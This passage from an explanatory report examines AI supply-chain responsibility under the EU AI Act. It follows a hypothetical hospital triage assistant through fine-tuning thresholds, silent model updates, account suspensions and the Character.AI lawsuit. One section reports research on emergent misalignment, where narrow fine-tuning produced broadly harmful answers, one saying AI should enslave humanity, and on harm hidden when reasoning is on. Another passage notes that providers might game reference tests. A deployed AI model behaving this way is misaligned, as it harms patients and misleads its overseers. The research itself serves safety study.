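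If firm B knew that its assistant underrated heart attacks in patients without chest pain, it would have to tell the hospital. But this duty covers only limitations the original provider knows about. Firm B should have looked for such problems, because its assistant was high-risk from the start. The maker of a general chatbot may have nothing to disclose, because it may never have tested the chatbot on triage.

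An original provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored this restriction would take on all the duties of a provider but have no right under this rule to the documentation it needed. The hospital therefore has a good reason not to use the product for triage, but it can act on that reason only if someone there has read the terms.

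The Act does not specify how clear the restriction has to be. Schnurr asks where it should appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address the related question of which systems are high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that, under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials otherwise showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A company that offered its chatbot to emergency departments in its instructions but prohibited triage in the small print might therefore be the provider of a high-risk system itself. However, the guidelines are not final, and the Commission may not apply the same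 standard to the duty to cooperate.

### The written agreement with suppliers

The duty to cooperate applies to firms that supplied a system. In the triage example, firm A supplied only a model and firm B built the system, so firm A has no system duties to give up. A different paragraph of Article 25 covers their relationship. It requires firm B to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service, component or process that it uses in its high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that firm B needs to comply with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

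The Act does not list the information suppliers should share. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, may publish voluntary contract terms. In the meantime, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes some categories, which the table applies to triage.

| Firm B's duty | What a supplier might share | Triage example |
| --- | --- | --- |
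| Manage risks | Intended purpose, known risks, safeguards and tests | Whether firm A tested its model on medical questions |
| Use suitable data | Content of the training data, quality checks and known gaps | Whether the data covered heart attacks in women |
| Achieve accuracy | How performance varies and what makes it worse | Whether misspelled notes lead to worse ratings |
| Monitor the system after sale | Changes, newly found faults and patches | Notice that firm A is about to update the model |
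| Report serious incidents | Incidents in other products that use the same input | A similar error in another company's assistant |
| Keep records | Whether the supplier keeps logs and will share them | What the model received when it rated the patient |

Schnurr recommends that the agreement cover both information the supplier volunteers and information the buyer requests. Firm B can ask for logs after an incident, but it cannot ask about an update it does not know about. He also suggests giving very sensitive material to a trusted third party, which could check it and assure firm B without revealing trade secrets.

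The agreement would matter most after an accident. If the woman with the aching back died, firm B would have to report a serious incident and investigate it. Schnurr notes that the Act's incident rules do not require suppliers to help with the investigation, so that duty has to come from the written agreement. If the agreement were vague, firm B might be able to show that the assistant had given the wrong rating but not why.

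Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. If firm B had downloaded a free base model instead of licensing firm A's, it would still need an agreement with the model's developer.

That could be difficult, because the developer might not know that firm B exists. A separate part of the Act excuses developers of free and open-source models, except models with systemic risk, from preparing standard documentation for firms that build on them. So firm B might need a tailored agreement from a developer that doesn't have to provide even the standard documents.

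### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Firm B has also changed the model itself, so it might have become a model provider. Article 25 and the rest of the Act leave this open, but the European Commission (2025) addressed it in guidelines. Under these, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

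The guidelines give an approximate formula for the computation involved in training many language models:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations training takes per parameter for each token, about two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the model.

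Suppose firm A trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Firm B then fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 million tokens of medical records.

| | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A's training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Firm B's fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

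Firm B's training compute is about 1/50,000 of the threshold. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the test depends only on the amount of text, and firm B would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens. If the record of one emergency visit were 200 tokens long, firm B's data would cover 500,000 visits, and it would need 25 billion to reach the threshold.

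If firm B doesn't know how much computation firm A used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Firm B's computation would still be about 800 times below this threshold, but the threshold is 63 times lower than the one based on firm A's real figure. A fine-tuner that knows less about the original model therefore faces a stricter test. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

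The Commission reasoned that a modification this large probably changes the model in ways its original provider could not have foreseen. It set a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify and said its approach might change.

Firms can estimate computation before they start fine-tuning, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour will change. Researchers have altered models' behaviour substantially with very little fine-tuning. The guidelines partly allow for this by treating the one-third figure as an indication of a significant change. The European Commission is firmer in an FAQ, which says that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice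 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A fine-tuner that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it added, not the whole model. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model would also count as having systemic risk, and the fine-tuner would have to notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties.

### Both tests on the triage assistant

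| Organisation | Duties for the model | Duties for the high-risk system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A | Yes, as the model's provider | None as provider, but it needs a written agreement with firm B |
| Firm B | No, because its fine-tuning is far below one third | Yes, as the system's provider |
| Hospital | No | A deployer's duties, unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the assistant |

Firm B has none of the duties for models but nearly all of those for the system. The system duties do not depend on how much fine-tuning it does. If it only gave firm A's model a page of instructions on triage, it would still be the provider of a high-risk system. Firm A's duties are fairly light because training its model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

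There is a good case for this division. Firm B chose to use the model for triage, knows what an emergency department needs, and can test the finished assistant on realistic cases. Firm A cannot anticipate everything its customers will build.

However, firm B has to answer for behaviour that it mostly did not create. Firm A trained the model on 150,000 times as much text as firm B did. Firm B can measure how often the assistant misses a heart attack without firm A's help, but finding out why and correcting it may require information or access that only firm A has. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers can deal with some risks, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, more effectively than downstream firms can. The written agreement is supposed to give firm B the information and access it needs, but the terms will depend partly on bargaining power, and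 a small medical software company may have little when negotiating with a large model provider.

### Supply chains with more than two firms

The agreements also become harder to make as the chain gets longer. Schnurr wrote both of his papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation. The paper on information sharing describes three kinds of chain.

In the simplest case, one company makes a model, another builds a general-purpose system around it, and a third uses that system for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses a model from OpenAI. A company that built a recruitment tool on Copilot would have a contract with Microsoft but might have none with OpenAI.

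In another case, a company rents a model through a cloud service and fine-tunes it on data from a specialist supplier. It has a contract with the cloud company but perhaps not with the firms that made the model or the data. The last case involves AI agents, which can carry out tasks by using other software. An agent might consult a search engine or another online service. The operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system, and nobody could have signed an agreement in advance.

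Schnurr criticizes Article 25 for mentioning only agreements between the high-risk provider and each supplier. A provider cannot make an agreement with a company it has never heard of. He proposes that each firm get the information it needs from its own suppliers, under existing contracts, and pass it on. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under this part of Article 25. They could rule out high-risk uses, unless their conduct showed that they knew about such a use and had accepted it.

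This would be more practical than asking firm B to find every company upstream. But if firm B obtained the model through a cloud service, firm A would have no direct duty to it, and firm B would depend on the cloud company to ask the right questions and pass on the answers. Schnurr accepts that Article 25 largely does not address duties further up the chain and that his proposal would need official guidance. It would also narrow the duties of large technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, although CERRE says its research is independent and the members are not responsible for the contents.

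### What applies now

Much of this is not yet in effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules begin to apply to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including triage systems. The rules for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

The EU postponed these dates partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Companies are also waiting for the Commission's guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and on substantial modification. Schnurr described both as forthcoming in June 2026, and neither appears to have come out by early December.

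The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has begun to use these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For the next year, regulators can enforce firm A's duties under the Act but not firm B's high-risk duties, even though firm B sells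 an assistant for emergency patients.

### Changes that nobody has to approve

Even when all the rules apply, a change can cause trouble without triggering any of them. In his paper on evolving systems, Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for surgery patients. One estimates each patient's risk before the operation. Another uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. A third, a ward monitor, also uses the estimate, setting tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients to limit false alarms. The fourth helps to allocate beds, based partly on the ward monitor's output.

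The vendor of the risk estimator then updates it with data from a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned for this kind of update in its conformity assessment, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated the anaesthetic system and the ward monitor with the old scores. If a patient's score falls, the ward monitor may now wait longer to raise an alarm, even though nobody has changed it.

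The same could happen to the triage assistant if firm A replaced its base model with a newer version. Firm B would have to decide whether the replacement was a substantial modification of its own system, which according to Schnurr depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. If firm A had not told firm B about the replacement, firm B might not know it had to make this decision. A system's original provider may also not learn that another firm has modified the system, since the Act does not appear to require that firm to tell the provider.

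On the Saturn V, a change that affected another contractor's stage went to a board with authority over both. The AI Act has no equivalent. Each provider judges its own changes, and each agreement covers one provider and one supplier. Firm A could agree to notify firm B before an update, but the hospital would not be a party to that agreement. The Commission can order firm A to correct a dangerous model, but it does not review ordinary updates for their effects on firm B's product. Regulators do assess how providers manage risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that if providers of systemic-risk models follow the EU's voluntary code, they must decide who inside the company oversees risks, owns them, monitors them and checks that the controls work. The code allocates these roles within one company, but the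 risk in Schnurr's hospital comes from the connections between four companies.

Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic review of whether many small updates to a system add up to a substantial modification, though he notes that this would add to providers' costs. Such a review would detect gradual changes in the risk estimator, but the ward monitor would pass because its vendor had not changed it.

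A board like Marshall's would be hard to reproduce because firm A may have thousands of customers with different products. Firm A could not reasonably let each one veto an update, particularly one that fixed a security fault for all the others.

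## Fine-tuning and model updates: when tested behaviour does not carry over

Even if firm A had only one customer, a change board could do little without knowing what a change would affect. Saturn V engineers could usually tell from the interface documents, because a change inside one stage did not affect its neighbours if the boundary stayed the same. An AI interface document would work similarly only if firm B's fine-tuning preserved the behaviour firm A had tested, and firm A's updates preserved the behaviour firm B had tested. Experiments since 2023 suggest that neither is safe to assume.

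### What fine-tuning does to the supplied model

A language model uses the same parameters to answer a question about chest pain and to refuse to help with a crime. Fine-tuning adjusts those parameters to make answers like those in the training data more likely. An adjustment that improves the medical answers can therefore weaken the refusals.

A common method called LoRA leaves firm A's weights as they were and trains a small set of extra ones, which firm B could later remove like a bolted-on part. But both sets of weights contribute to every answer, so storing them in separate files does not keep their effects separate.

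*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data could erode a model's safety training. For *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four small models on up to five subjects, including medicine and law, and tested the results on seven sets of requests that a model should refuse. Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less reliably than the originals. The size of the change depended on both the model and the subject, so *SafeTune* recommends testing each fine-tuned model rather than assuming that a harmless subject is safe.

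Results for medical models are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with general-purpose counterparts and finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. One family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer, while three others were less safe. The fine-tuning method also matters. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a model given ordinary LoRA training on medical questions complied with 33 to 38 percent of harmful requests on three benchmarks. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved them much better, but made answers in the new subject slightly less accurate. Firm B could choose such a method, but it would first have to know that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

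Safety measurements of fine-tuned models are hard to write into a contract. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the scoring system. Some fine-tuned models responded to safety questions with incoherent text, which automated scorers could not judge reliably. A clause requiring that fine-tuning "must not reduce safety" would mean little unless it named the benchmark and the scorer.

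In triage, the main concern is whether fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement in ways that ordinary tests miss. Refusals matter less because nurses seldom ask the assistant to help with crimes.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws and then asked them about other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, describes toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, most often from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family. Kaplan mentions one answer that said AI should enslave humanity. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same flawed code mostly did not when the request presented it as educational. A firm that inspected only the answers in its training data could therefore have missed that the framing of the requests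 mattered.

The effect can be small. Kaplan cites a later study of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of such answers from 0.07 percent to 0.68 percent.

Kaplan's own experiment is closer to the triage example. He fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Kaplan then asked the fine-tuned models medical questions that were not in the training data. The table gives the share of Qwen's answers that were harmful.

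| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

These figures are probably too low, because the model that scored the answers recognised only 77 percent of answers already known to be harmful.

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75 percent harmful answers looked almost as safe as the one trained only on correct advice. The damage was still in the weights, but reasoning kept most of it out of the answers, much as liquid air had protected the J-2's igniter line on the ground. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a busy emergency department would have good reason to do so. If firm B had tested the assistant only with full reasoning and the hospital then shortened or disabled it, the hospital would be using a configuration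 that nobody had tested.

Kaplan's results suggest that if some of firm B's records contained bad medical decisions, normal testing might not reveal their effect on the model. The results are not evidence that ordinary medical training makes a model dangerous, because Kaplan chose the harmful answers deliberately and the models trained only on correct advice gave almost none.

Small safety tests can also be imprecise. Qwen refused 87 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 79 percent after training on correct advice, but the test had only 35 requests, so Kaplan could not rule out chance. The smallest change that a test of that size could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. He calculated that halving that minimum takes four times as many requests.

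### Effects that build up across components

Firms can also alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. A filter blocks some requests or answers, a retrieval system looks up documents and adds them to the request, and tools let the model use other software. Firm A, firm B and the hospital could each add some of these.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's surroundings can affect its behaviour. The researchers held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested ChatGPT-4o on its website and through an API, the connection that lets a customer's software use a model. Bad behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API, and the website version referred the user to outside help 40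 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way, so a tester could not simply apply a correction to API results. The researchers assumed, from OpenAI's documentation, that the website and the API used the same underlying model.

When several firms add instructions to a model, none of them may be able to explain its behaviour. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of a model that becomes biased against some groups of people. A firm cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another firm's, or the combination. Part of the difficulty is what Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". Cen and colleagues explain that this means firms can see little of the supply chain beyond the companies they have contracts with.

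In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for effects that build up as one component's output becomes another's input. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies this as a crisis, and the chatbot's model receives a crisis plan along with the message. The remark ends in a formal report, even though each component may have done what its maker intended.

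Neumann and Singh argue that testing the components separately would miss this, while testing only the finished chatbot might show that something was wrong but not why. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often the problem occurs. Other research does little to fill that gap. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents, nearly all from searches in late 2024, and found only 58 on AI audits that examined how parts worked together. Almost two-thirds of those proposed or discussed a method instead of applying one. Davis and colleagues report that aerospace, by contrast, has had such audits since the 1960s and requires the whole system to be tested when a fault lies in the system as a whole.

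### Blended soup and rockets

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the result of combining AI components to a blended soup. Nobody can easily separate a fine-tuned model into its ingredients. The paper calls such supply chains non-modular. Lego bricks, by contrast, keep their shape and colour when joined, and anyone can take them apart again.

The Saturn V was not entirely modular either, since pogo vibration arose from several parts acting together. But engineers could measure how each part vibrated, calculate the combined effect and correct the calculation when it proved wrong. Firm B has no comparable way to calculate how training on half a million patient records will change firm A's model, so it has to train the model and test the result.

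*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may come from how several firms' technologies interact and may appear only when somebody uses the system. It argues that if several firms contributed to an outcome, making one of them responsible for the whole is incoherent. This is a good objection to choosing one firm to hold responsible after an accident. It is weaker when an integrator agreed beforehand to answer for the combination and had the access and authority to test it. Marshall, for example, had to get rid of pogo even though it had not caused the problem alone.

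### What firms can hold still

One way to make a model behave more like a part with a stable boundary is to let the model provider do the fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the customer cleans its data and uploads it. The provider then trains the model on its own computers, hosts it without ever giving the customer the weights, and charges for both training and hosting.

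Under this arrangement, firm A would know that a medical version of its model existed. It would also have the original model, the new one and the training data, so it could repeat its safety tests and compare the results. This is the nearest equivalent to Marshall's offices inside its contractors' plants, although here the supplier would be inspecting its customer's work. The arrangement would not oblige firm A to run those tests, and the hospital's patients might object to firm B sending their records to another company.

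Firm B could also stay on a fixed version of the model while firm A released others. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that all nine of the large providers examined offered dated or otherwise numbered versions through their APIs. This partly answers the objection that firm A cannot give thousands of customers a veto, because each customer could decide when to move, at least until firm A retired the old version.

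The evidence that fixed model versions stay unchanged is encouraging for some providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check this from outside. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for each possible choice, and some APIs report the highest of these. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices for one OpenAI model, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents.

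Researchers monitored 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services from OpenAI. The average was 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, a hospital that used one service for three years would see two or three. Almost all the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which many companies host. The host can change the software, the hardware or the numerical precision of the weights, even though a customer might expect these models to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

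The method works only if the service reports probabilities, and just 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on a large marketplace did so. It also cannot distinguish a new model from a change in the computers running the old one, so Firm B would know that it needed to repeat its tests but not what had changed.

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to find out whether anything has stopped working. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) build an approval process around it in *Test Before You Deploy*. The customer writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by type of risk, and sets a minimum result for each group. If a new version falls short in any group, a "compatibility gate" stops the customer from adopting it until somebody has reviewed the problem. For triage, heart attacks without chest pain could be a separate group, so an update that improved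 the average rating but missed more of them would fail.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea with 25 programming tasks and seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured output did not. One newer model wrapped its answers in extra information, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. If a new version of firm A's model did something similar, the hospital's software might be unable to read even a correct urgency rating. The trial was small, and the researchers did much of it by hand. They also saw a function pass every test one day and fail one the next day, though the model name had not changed. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but its normal randomness could also explain the result.

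The gate is the closest thing in these proposals to a change board, but it only lets firm B refuse a new version. Firm B still cannot make firm A keep the old one available.

### When the supplier changes the model

Customers often use a general name for a model instead of a fixed version, and the provider can point that name at a new model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while replacing the model behind it in ten documented releases. When Kirgis and colleagues retested ChatGPT-5 through the API two months after their first test, the balance between good and bad behaviour had reversed. The name they used ended in "latest", so customers had at least some indication that the model could change.

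Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects users and the provider does not disclose it. Eight of the nine providers they examined published release notes, but these covered new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only two providers flagged changes that mattered for safety.

Most of the providers also published detailed safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, uses the name "gpt-5-main" and does not give the date of the version tested, although the API offers dated versions. Anthropic came closest because its reports name a fixed version. One person did the scoring from public information, which would not show any better assurances that a large customer might get in a private contract.

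The gap does not seem technically necessary. Replicate, a company that hosts other firms' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. If the contents change, so does the code. A hospital could record the hash of the version it tested and later request that version.

Some changes are accidental. In August 2025, errors in Anthropic's systems misrouted up to 16 percent of requests for one Claude model, according to the company's account, which Chishti and colleagues cite. Nobody had proposed the change, so a change board would have had nothing to review, and only monitoring could have caught it.

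Providers also retire models. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore have had deadlines 143 days apart, depending on which company they bought it from. Retirement is harder for a fine-tuner than for an ordinary customer. Firm B would have to repeat its medical fine-tuning on the replacement model and test the result again.

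### The day Belo lost access

On 17 April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, from Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that about 60 employees relied on Claude in their daily work and lost their past conversations and their connections to other software. According to Business Today's *Never put all your eggs in one basket* (2026), Anthropic's message said that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that broke its usage policy. The message did not explain which rule Belo had broken or how. Belo could appeal only through an online form.

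Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, following public complaints, and the only apparent explanation was that the suspension was a false positive. The OECD's incident database entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), classifies the case as an AI incident because the mistake disrupted the company's work. Davis and colleagues describe the accounts as downstream of Belo, but the news reports indicate that they belonged to its own staff. The suspension therefore interrupted office work but did not necessarily affect Belo's customers. If firm B's triage assistant had depended on a similar account, a hospital could have lost the assistant overnight.

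Two months later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company concluded it had to disable both models for everyone and did so that night. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives then asked the government to lift the ban. A promise of notice from Anthropic would not have protected its customers, because Anthropic had no notice itself, so they needed a second model that they had already tested.

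### What a change board would have required

A board like Marshall's would have wanted a description of any planned update before anyone made it. Firm A would explain what was different and which behaviour it expected to change. Firm B would run its tests on the old and new versions, and the hospital would check the new version with its own software and settings. The old version would stay in use until all three had agreed to the change.

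The board would also need a rule for which changes deserved this much attention. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a smaller measurable shift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a prompt, filter, tool or similar component would require an entry in a public log. They leave the thresholds open, and they warn that providers might learn to do well on the reference tests while other behaviour changed.

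Marshall sorted changes differently, by whose part they affected. Firm A cannot know whose work a change will affect when its model has thousands of uses, so measuring the change itself is probably the more practical starting point. But a shift too small to trigger anything could still matter in triage if it concerned heart attacks.

Security repairs and other urgent fixes would need a separate route. The board could let firm A make them at once, provided firm A told firm B immediately and firm B then repeated its tests.

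Suspensions raise a similar conflict. Warning a criminal before closing an account could defeat the purpose, but Belo was an identifiable company with about 60 users. It had an online form, whereas Rudolph's staff at Marshall could use his charts to find someone to call when a valve failed. An agreement for a hospital could require a named person to review any suspension before it took effect, except in an emergency, and to take calls about it afterwards.

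### What an AI interface document could contain

The four categories in NASA's interface procedure translate fairly well to AI. Physical fit corresponds to the format of requests and answers, and functional terms to how well the model performs. Procedural terms would cover updates, retirement and suspension. Environmental terms, which deal with the effects of one part on another, are the hardest to write. The table sets out what firm A and firm B could agree today.

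| Clause | Could they write it? | Could firm B check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact version of the model | Yes | Partly; a hash or probability tracking would help where the service offers it |
| Format of the urgency rating | Yes | Yes, with automated tests |
| Minimum results on agreed patient cases | Yes | Yes, but only for cases like those tested |
| Reasoning settings, prompts and filters | Yes | Its own, but not those that firm A keeps hidden |
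| Notice of updates and a retirement date | Yes | It could see a retirement but might miss a silent update |
| Contact and backup if access stops | Yes | Yes, by rehearsing a shutdown |
| No damage from fine-tuning to behaviour outside the tests | Only as a promise | No |
| No harmful effects when components interact | Only as a promise | No, although tests of the whole system would find some |

Firm B would also need permission to test. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms that banned benchmarking, or restricted competitive use in ways that might discourage it. Two companies could remove this obstacle in a private agreement.

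Firm B would need a lot of evidence even for the clauses it could check. If a system passes *n* independent test cases without a mistake, a common statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 100 heart attacks without chest pain, firm B would need about 300 such cases with no misses, or about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Firm B could reuse the cases after an update if it had kept them out of the training data. If the hospital turned reasoning off, firm B would have to run them all again with that setting.

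## Character.AI and the new EU product law: who pays after harm

A triage assistant that passed all 300 test cases could still miss nearly 1 in 100 heart attacks of that kind. Firm A, firm B and the hospital would need to know who pays when it fails. The same question arose in an American lawsuit over Character.AI, an entertainment chatbot, where a company was accused of supplying the technology inside another company's product.

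### The case against Character.AI and Google

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people chat with AI characters. Sewell Setzer began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became strongly attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which of Garcia's claims could continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A court at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so what follows is Garcia's account. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Shazeer and De Freitas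 left that November and launched Character.AI almost a year later. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that gave it a licence to the company's model, and it rehired both founders.

Garcia claimed that the app was a defective product, that the defendants were negligent and had failed to warn parents, and that they had deceived users into thinking the characters were real people. She also wanted to recover the benefit they had gained from her son's subscription and data. Judge Anne Conway let all of these claims proceed and dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress.

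The defendants had argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Conway was not prepared to treat the words as speech at that stage. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions. This distinction could be hard to apply in a triage case, because a wrong urgency rating is information, but the patient's lawyers would say that it came from a design defect.

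### When a supplier counts as the maker of a component

Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. According to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025), a Google spokesperson also denied that the company had created "any component part of it". Garcia argued that it had. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

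- The component was defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Garcia first had to show that Google had supplied a component. Conway wrote that merely using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made publicly available, would not make Character.AI's app contain a Google component. She compared this with an earlier case in which a court refused to treat drug companies as component suppliers just because makers of generic versions had copied their labels. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the founders had developed the app on Google's architecture.

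On the question of integration, Conway relied on the cloud service. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's specialised chips. Conway contrasted this with a 2006 case about seats in cars made by Saturn, an American car brand. The seat supplier had worked with the carmaker on the design, but the court did not consider this substantial participation in the integration.

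Under these rules, if firm A licensed its model to firm B and had no further involvement, firm A would be liable only if the model itself was defective. If firm A's engineers also helped firm B build the triage assistant, a court could hold firm A liable for a defect that arose from the combination. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise firm A to limit its involvement, whereas Marshall worked closely with its contractors.

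Another of Garcia's claims could discourage safety research. She accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it. Her evidence that Google knew included internal reports in which its employees had studied the dangers of its models. Conway found this evidence sufficient for the claim to proceed, and distinguished Google's tailored service from services open to everybody. A firm that never looked for such dangers would have no reports for a plaintiff to use, though ignorance would not protect it if its component was defective.

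Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support these claims. Google never had to answer them at a trial.

### A settlement and a bankruptcy

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported by ABC 17 News. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not immediately release the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because the parties settled, as the families of the Apollo 1 crew did, no jury decided how to divide the fault.

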